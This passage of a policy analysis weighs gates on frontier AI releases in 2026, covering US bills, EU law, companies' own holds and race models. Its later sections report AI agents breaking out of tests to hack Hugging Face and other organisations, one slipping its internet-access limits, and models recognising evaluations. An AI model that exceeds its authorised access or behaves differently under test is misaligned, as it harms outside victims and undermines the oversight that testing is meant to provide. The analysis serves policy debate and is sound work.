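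Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three. The Commerce Secretary could refuse a release if a model failed government safety standards. The department could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to keep overseeing the research, so it could ban fully automated AI development. The draft has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and two Democratic sponsors, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs. Its weakness is that most of its rules would not apply for 18 months, and OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 in the 18 months before December 2026. Emergency orders would be available almost at once.

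Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. It would require developers to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks no later than its release, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act section by section*, 2026). Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to it. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) says the outline sets a federal minimum for safeguards, while Hashim and colleagues say it has no binding federal safety standards. Both could be right if the minimum covers audits and disclosure but not how safe a model has to be.

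The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on outside verifiers, a form of delegation. Unlike Boeing's representatives, who were Boeing employees, these verifiers would not be employed by the developers. Much would still depend on who chooses and pays the verifier, because one that needs the next contract has a similar reason to keep quiet.

Negotiators produced the Senate draft in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws. By December the leading House proposals had dropped that idea.

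The AI Kill Switch Act would create a recall power. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). No new model could meet the revenue condition on the day of its release. The bill also excludes incidents during structured tests. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident that inspired it, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would not have covered that breach, because it began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. An ordinary pre-market gate would not have covered it either, because the harm came before any sale. The SAFE AI Act and the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft from the Future of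 Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks, both require testing before a company uses its own model internally.

What happens if the regulator is late may matter as much as who the regulator is. The American drug law of 1938 let a company sell a new drug if the regulator missed its deadline, while the 1962 law made the company wait for approval. A licensing law for AI has to choose between these rules. Under the first, a testing centre with $10 million a year would let many models through unexamined. Under the second, the same centre could hold up the whole industry. A fixed deadline with enough staff to meet it avoids the choice, and the FDA used drug companies' fees to hire that staff. The office that the FRONTIER Act would create could also charge developers fees, according to *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office*.

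### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promised to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time of release, though the Commission doesn't have to respond. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15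 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the market. Systems for uses that the law calls high-risk, such as screening job applicants, do need a check before sale, but in most cases the maker carries it out. The Union has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

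### Holds that developers imposed on themselves

In 2026 companies also delayed their own models, sometimes for longer than any government did. The table compares the main American cases.

| Model | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Offered only to selected partners from April | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | Withdrawn on 12 June, within days of its launch | Commerce Department |
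| Claude Mythos 5 | Withdrawn on 12 June, back for a small group on 26 June | Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Limited to approved customers from 26 June, cleared for broad release on 8 July | OpenAI, at the administration's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Training paused in August, gradual release from 3 September with its cyber abilities restricted | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved | OpenAI |

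After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in another training run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. By the end of the month it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

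Other companies also paused or delayed work. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models had broken into real organisations during tests. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns.

None of these companies had a promise from its rivals to stop as well. In the worked example, a firm that stopped without such a promise would lose. But the hazards of 2026 were no longer hidden. A company whose agents had already attacked an outside business could expect lawsuits, investigations and angry customers if it happened again, so a second incident could have hurt it more than losing a few weeks' lead.

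The holds depended on that calculation, and companies can change their minds. In February, before the incidents, Anthropic had revised its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and outsiders had to rely on its own account for most of what it found.

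### The four measures

Registration delayed China's first public chatbots by several months, but its effect on later models looks small. In the United States, government action delayed GPT-5.6 by at least 12 days and made Mythos 5 unavailable to everyone for two weeks, but it did not visibly reduce the number of releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, an updated Fable on 1 September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in the same period.

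China's rules led companies to run thousands of test questions, mostly about political and social content. The American review focused on cyberattacks. The classified tests may be excellent, but companies can't prepare for them without seeing them, and other researchers can't check or build on the results.

Neither system clearly reduced the reward for being first. Registration made Chinese companies wait together at the start, which protected the careful ones. In Washington, the delays affected one company at a time. Anthropic's best public model was off the market while OpenAI prepared its launch, and OpenAI then had to wait for officials to approve its customers. A company that can lose its lead in an afternoon has less reason to rush but more reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

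There is no public evidence that either gate prevented a serious harm. The Commerce Department may have stopped someone from misusing Fable 5, but if Anthropic was right that competing models had the same weakness, an attacker could have used one of those.

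## The case for and against a gate on frontier AI

The gates already tried have produced little evidence, so the argument over a permanent one rests on comparisons with other industries, economic theory and what went wrong inside AI companies in 2026. Much of the case for a gate comes from Anthropic and much of the opposition from free-market think tanks, though at least one think-tank writer thinks the present American system may be worse.

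### Anthropic's proposal

On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explaining why he no longer thought transparency laws were enough. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take, so a law written then might have demanded pointless tests and missed the real risks. He thought the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had settled the question, and that biological risks might soon follow.

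Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted a regulator modeled on the FAA, with the government able to block or reverse a release. Cars fit the comparison poorly, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear materials more than airliners, and would then need stricter rules.

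The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for the four risks, publish a risk report at least every six months and let an independent evaluator examine their most capable models.

Some of its provisions address weaknesses in older gates. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer, whereas Boeing paid the people who checked its aircraft for the FAA. The government could assign evaluators at random, so a company couldn't shop for a lenient one. Compliance would give no protection from lawsuits, unlike FDA clearance in the early 1990s.

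OpenAI had published a different plan eight days earlier. Under that plan, according to an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a government centre would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

### Whether a company can test alone

A firm in the worked example loses by running a year-long test that its rival skips. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI developers as facing a similar problem after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to prepare. That July more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the government to help build tools for slowing development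 if it became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Their request makes most sense if none of their employers could slow down for long on its own.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the employees' argument. It found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but was much less certain how far this would speed up AI development or what harm it might do. It still favoured some preparation.

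Anthropic's behaviour counts against the strongest version of the argument. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and Amodei called the delays costly.

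The worked example suggests why a company might do this unprompted. In it, a year's lead is worth 30. If the value of a lead shrinks in proportion to its length, a six-week lead is worth about 3.5, less than the 10 a firm could expect to lose by skipping the hidden test. Anthropic could also afford to wait because it had just raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The argument that no company can test alone is much stronger for a year's delay, or for a company with less money.

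### Objections to a gate

The most common objection is delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug typically takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often stays in use. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Center for Data Innovation), cites five to nine years for FAA reviews of new aircraft. Delaying a general-purpose model could also do wider harm than delaying a drug, which affects patients with one disease, because it could hold back medicine, software and much of the rest of the economy.

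The drug figure includes years of research as well as the official review, which for Vioxx took six months. The 30 days in the June executive order would use up 7% to 10% of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. Customers could keep using the previous model, so they would lose only the improvement. But the improvement might be large, and an understaffed agency could take far longer than 30 days.

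Officials also have a reason to be slow, because people blame them more for accidents than for delayed benefits. Amodei partly accepts this, since his essay asks the FDA to prepare to approve AI-discovered drugs faster, because the agency's procedures assume that most drugs will fail. He doesn't explain why an AI regulator would avoid similar habits, though limiting it to four risks would help.

A second group of critics expects a gate to protect the largest companies. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb the cost of approval more easily than a start-up. He was not surprised that Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Evidence from medical devices supports his argument, since many new firms entered the market after the FDA relaxed its requirements.

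Anthropic's size thresholds would exempt most start-ups. But Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense. Such a threshold would make small developers subject to the gate, so lawmakers may not be able to keep exempting small companies while covering every dangerous model.

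Critics worry more about favouritism than about cost. Castro recalls Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War and asks how it would have gone if the government could have held up all the company's new models. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warns that an administration could demand concessions in return for approval, first on safety and later on what a model may say.

These critics describe something that can also happen without a licensing law. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) says that FDA-style approval is deeply flawed but at least provides due process and oversight by Congress. The June order against Anthropic had no published criteria or established way to appeal. According to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt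 all new model deployments". Londoño wants Congress to set limits by law but doesn't want an FDA for AI.

Anthropic offers several possible limits on the regulator's power to block a model. The regulator might have to ask a court to do it. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reported that the company repeated this idea in an October letter to the governor. The regulator might also have to rely on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of serious risk, rather than its own assessment. This would make favouritism harder, but the regulator could not act on a danger that everyone else had missed. Under a similar rule, the FAA would have needed Boeing or an outside evaluator to agree before it could ground the 737 MAX.

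Another objection concerns speech. Castro argues that AI models are closer to publishing than to pharmaceuticals, and American law generally doesn't let the government approve publications in advance. The concern is reasonable, since political content comes first on the list of risks in China's registration system. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon involves far less judgement about opinions, so a law limited to tests of this kind would be easier to defend in court than a broad one, though it could still lose.

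Lyons would rely on companies' self-interest and on lawsuits. He notes that Anthropic limited access to Mythos without a government order. Lawsuits reveal which designs cause injuries, so industry standards can improve. But those lessons come only after people are injured, and Shavell's model shows that liability fails when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. The harm from a large cyberattack or an epidemic could exceed what even a company as rich as Anthropic owns.

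### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Carpenter and Ezell asked in 2024 whether the conditions that make approval work for drugs also hold for AI. They thought most did not yet, but might later.

**A definable product.** A drug is a fixed molecule, but an AI model changes when someone trains it further on new examples (fine-tuning) or connects it to new tools. Lawmakers and companies have proposed clearer definitions. Anthropic's framework would require new documentation when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors or has materially weaker safeguards. The second condition matters because a model's safety depends partly on the safeguards around it. Londoño reports that when Fable 5 came back on sale, its safeguards passed more requests to weaker models.

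This works when a developer runs the model on its own computers. But anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and remove its safeguards, so a regulator would have to judge the most dangerous version someone could plausibly make from it. The regulator would have to do this before release, because nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded. Open-weight models therefore make a gate more important and harder to design.

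**Identifiable firms.** Carpenter and Ezell worried that cheaper training would multiply the number of developers. The most capable American models still come from a few companies, and the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. Tracing an incident to a particular company's model is harder. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website in September, the research group Transluce found tactics like those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, KTVU reports. Monitoring for harm after release is difficult if nobody knows which product caused it.

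**Measurable risks.** A drug trial can measure how often a drug damages the liver, but in 2024 researchers had no equivalent for catastrophic AI risks. Evidence about hacking has since improved, partly because models have broken into real organisations. But the Institute for Security and Technology found in June 2026 that evaluators still lacked agreed methods for measuring loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even cyber and biological capabilities. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) suggested that FDA methods suit particular applications better than general models, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance.

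Models that recognise tests make this worse. Carpenter and Ezell had warned that training might lead a model to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, but a regulator can no longer assume that it behaves the same. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, whereas a language model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

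**Observable testing.** The FDA knows which trials a drug company is running, but in 2024 AI developers shared little about their tests. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators access to unredacted reports and to the models, but current practice falls well short of that. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins by reviewing 141,000 past test runs, so even the company running the tests may not immediately know what happened.

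**Enforceable rules.** Carpenter and Ezell thought regulators could detect large training runs from the computing power they use. The June order showed that the American government can quickly get a domestic company to withdraw a model. Passing a law has been harder. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. American car regulators similarly came to require equipment that most companies already planned to fit.

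### Training, internal use or release

The July attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Axios describes the attack as an autonomous attempt to score higher on the test. According to KTVU, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own system was responsible.

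A gate at the point of sale would have missed this attack. It would also miss most of the risk that most worries Helen Toner, interim head of a security research centre at Georgetown University. In remarks reproduced by the campaign group Encode, she says many of the worst risks come from how companies use models internally. She thinks extra barriers to release would lengthen the time in which only the company can examine its best models.

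Most of the drafts in Congress focus on release. The July version of *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A gate could apply before release, as the table shows.

| Gate before | What the regulator could examine | Harm it could prevent | Main weakness |
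|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Security plans and results from earlier models | Theft of a model the company can't protect | There is no finished model to test |
| Internal use | The model and the limits on what it can reach | Attacks or uncontrolled AI research inside the company | Outsiders can't easily see how staff use a model |
| Release | The model with its safeguards | Misuse by customers | Harm may already have happened |

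Anthropic has imposed a small version of the second gate on itself. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's staff must wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. In November, Amodei also asked for risk assessments that cover models used inside the companies. Anthropic's June framework had already included such models in its risk reports, but the blocking power it described applied mainly to deployment.

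Even a gate on internal use might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents broke out during a test. The models in the incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic also broke out during tests. An outside security company was running Meta's test, so independent evaluators can also fail to contain a model. A law that requires more tests of hacking ability could cause more break-ins unless it also controls how companies and evaluators run those tests.

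The closest precedent is the FDA's power, since 1962, to review a drug company's plan for testing on people before the tests begin. Before a dangerous test, an AI regulator could similarly review how a company will isolate and monitor its agents. This would take less time than judging a finished model, and it would address the kind of failure that has already happened.

### What the formal models say

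Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. A disaster gives everyone 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to one another.

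Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It does better by cutting safety whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can't choose more than that without being undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

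The paper's model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If neither team may choose a safety level below 0.6, the leader can go up to 0.8 and still win. The chance of disaster then falls to 20%, half the 40% that the minimum allows, because the leader can use its lead to be safer when its rival can't go below the minimum. This supports the argument for a common standard. But the disaster in this model happens when a team builds the AI, so a gate at release would come too late.

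In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the risk rises when teams know more about each other's skills, because a team that knows it is close behind has more reason to cut back on safety. Public reports on what each company's AI can do might therefore increase the risk, especially without a minimum standard.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models a race in which developers copy whichever strategy earns more, and finds that safety rules help only in some races. Suppose skipping safety makes a developer 50% faster, and the prize for finishing first is far larger than any other income. Skipping safety is then better for the group if the chance of a ruinous failure is below a third, the point at which the risk exactly offsets the extra speed (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). But careless developers tend to spread until that chance reaches 78%, because a careless developer racing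 a careful one takes the whole prize. A safety rule therefore helps when the chance of failure is between 33% and 78%. Below that range it slows useful work, and above it developers become careful without a rule.

Those percentages shouldn't guide policy directly, because the simple version assumes that a failure harms only the developer that caused it. If each failure also did nine times as much damage to outsiders as to the developer, the lower limit would fall from 33% to about 3%. Amodei and his critics mainly disagree about how much damage failures would do to outsiders, and the critics expect most harms to be small enough to correct later.

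*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the adoption of a new technology rather than a race. The technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous, and society learns over time whether it is. The best policy in the model is to adopt it slowly at first and faster as evidence of safety builds up. If the possible damage grows with the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. This is a reply to the argument that AI's benefits are too large to justify any delay.

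But their result doesn't clearly support a single national gate. Companies that don't bear all the harm from a disaster adopt the technology inefficiently, and a rule that treats every sector alike helps but generally isn't enough. A model might be acceptable for office work long before it is acceptable for controlling a power grid, but a release gate approves or blocks it for both.

### Rivals abroad

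A foreign drug company needs FDA approval before it can sell in the United States, so the American gate applies to foreign and domestic companies alike. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European drug regulators eventually moved towards the stricter American rules, contrary to the usual fear that countries will compete by lowering their standards. But an American can download a Chinese open-weight AI model even if its developer sells nothing in the United States. Castro concludes that a gate would burden American companies without keeping dangerous abilities from determined criminals.

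Amodei's answer is a coalition of democracies that coordinate their testing rules, share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries. He hopes the benefits of membership would gradually draw in other countries. Denying chips to a rival should increase the leader's advantage, which leaves it more room for safety, but it may also increase enmity. In the formula from Armstrong and colleagues, if the lead rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the winner's safety level stays at 0.4.

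Theft of model weights could undermine both a gate and a chip embargo. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American models' weights, though he offers no proof. A requirement to protect the weights would be useful whatever other countries do, because it would keep foreign rivals from copying the models. Anthropic said it was delaying its next model partly to improve the security of its weights.

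How much of a lead a gate would give up depends on whether it applies to release or to training. A release gate delays sales, which pay for research, but the company can keep training its next model while it waits. A 30-day review would delay each release by about a month, and the delays wouldn't add up. A training gate slows development itself, so a foreign rival could catch up by the full length of the delay. Amodei wrote in November that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and in the same essay announced a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's own training. He evidently thought the American lead, or at least Anthropic's, was long enough to give up some of it for safety.
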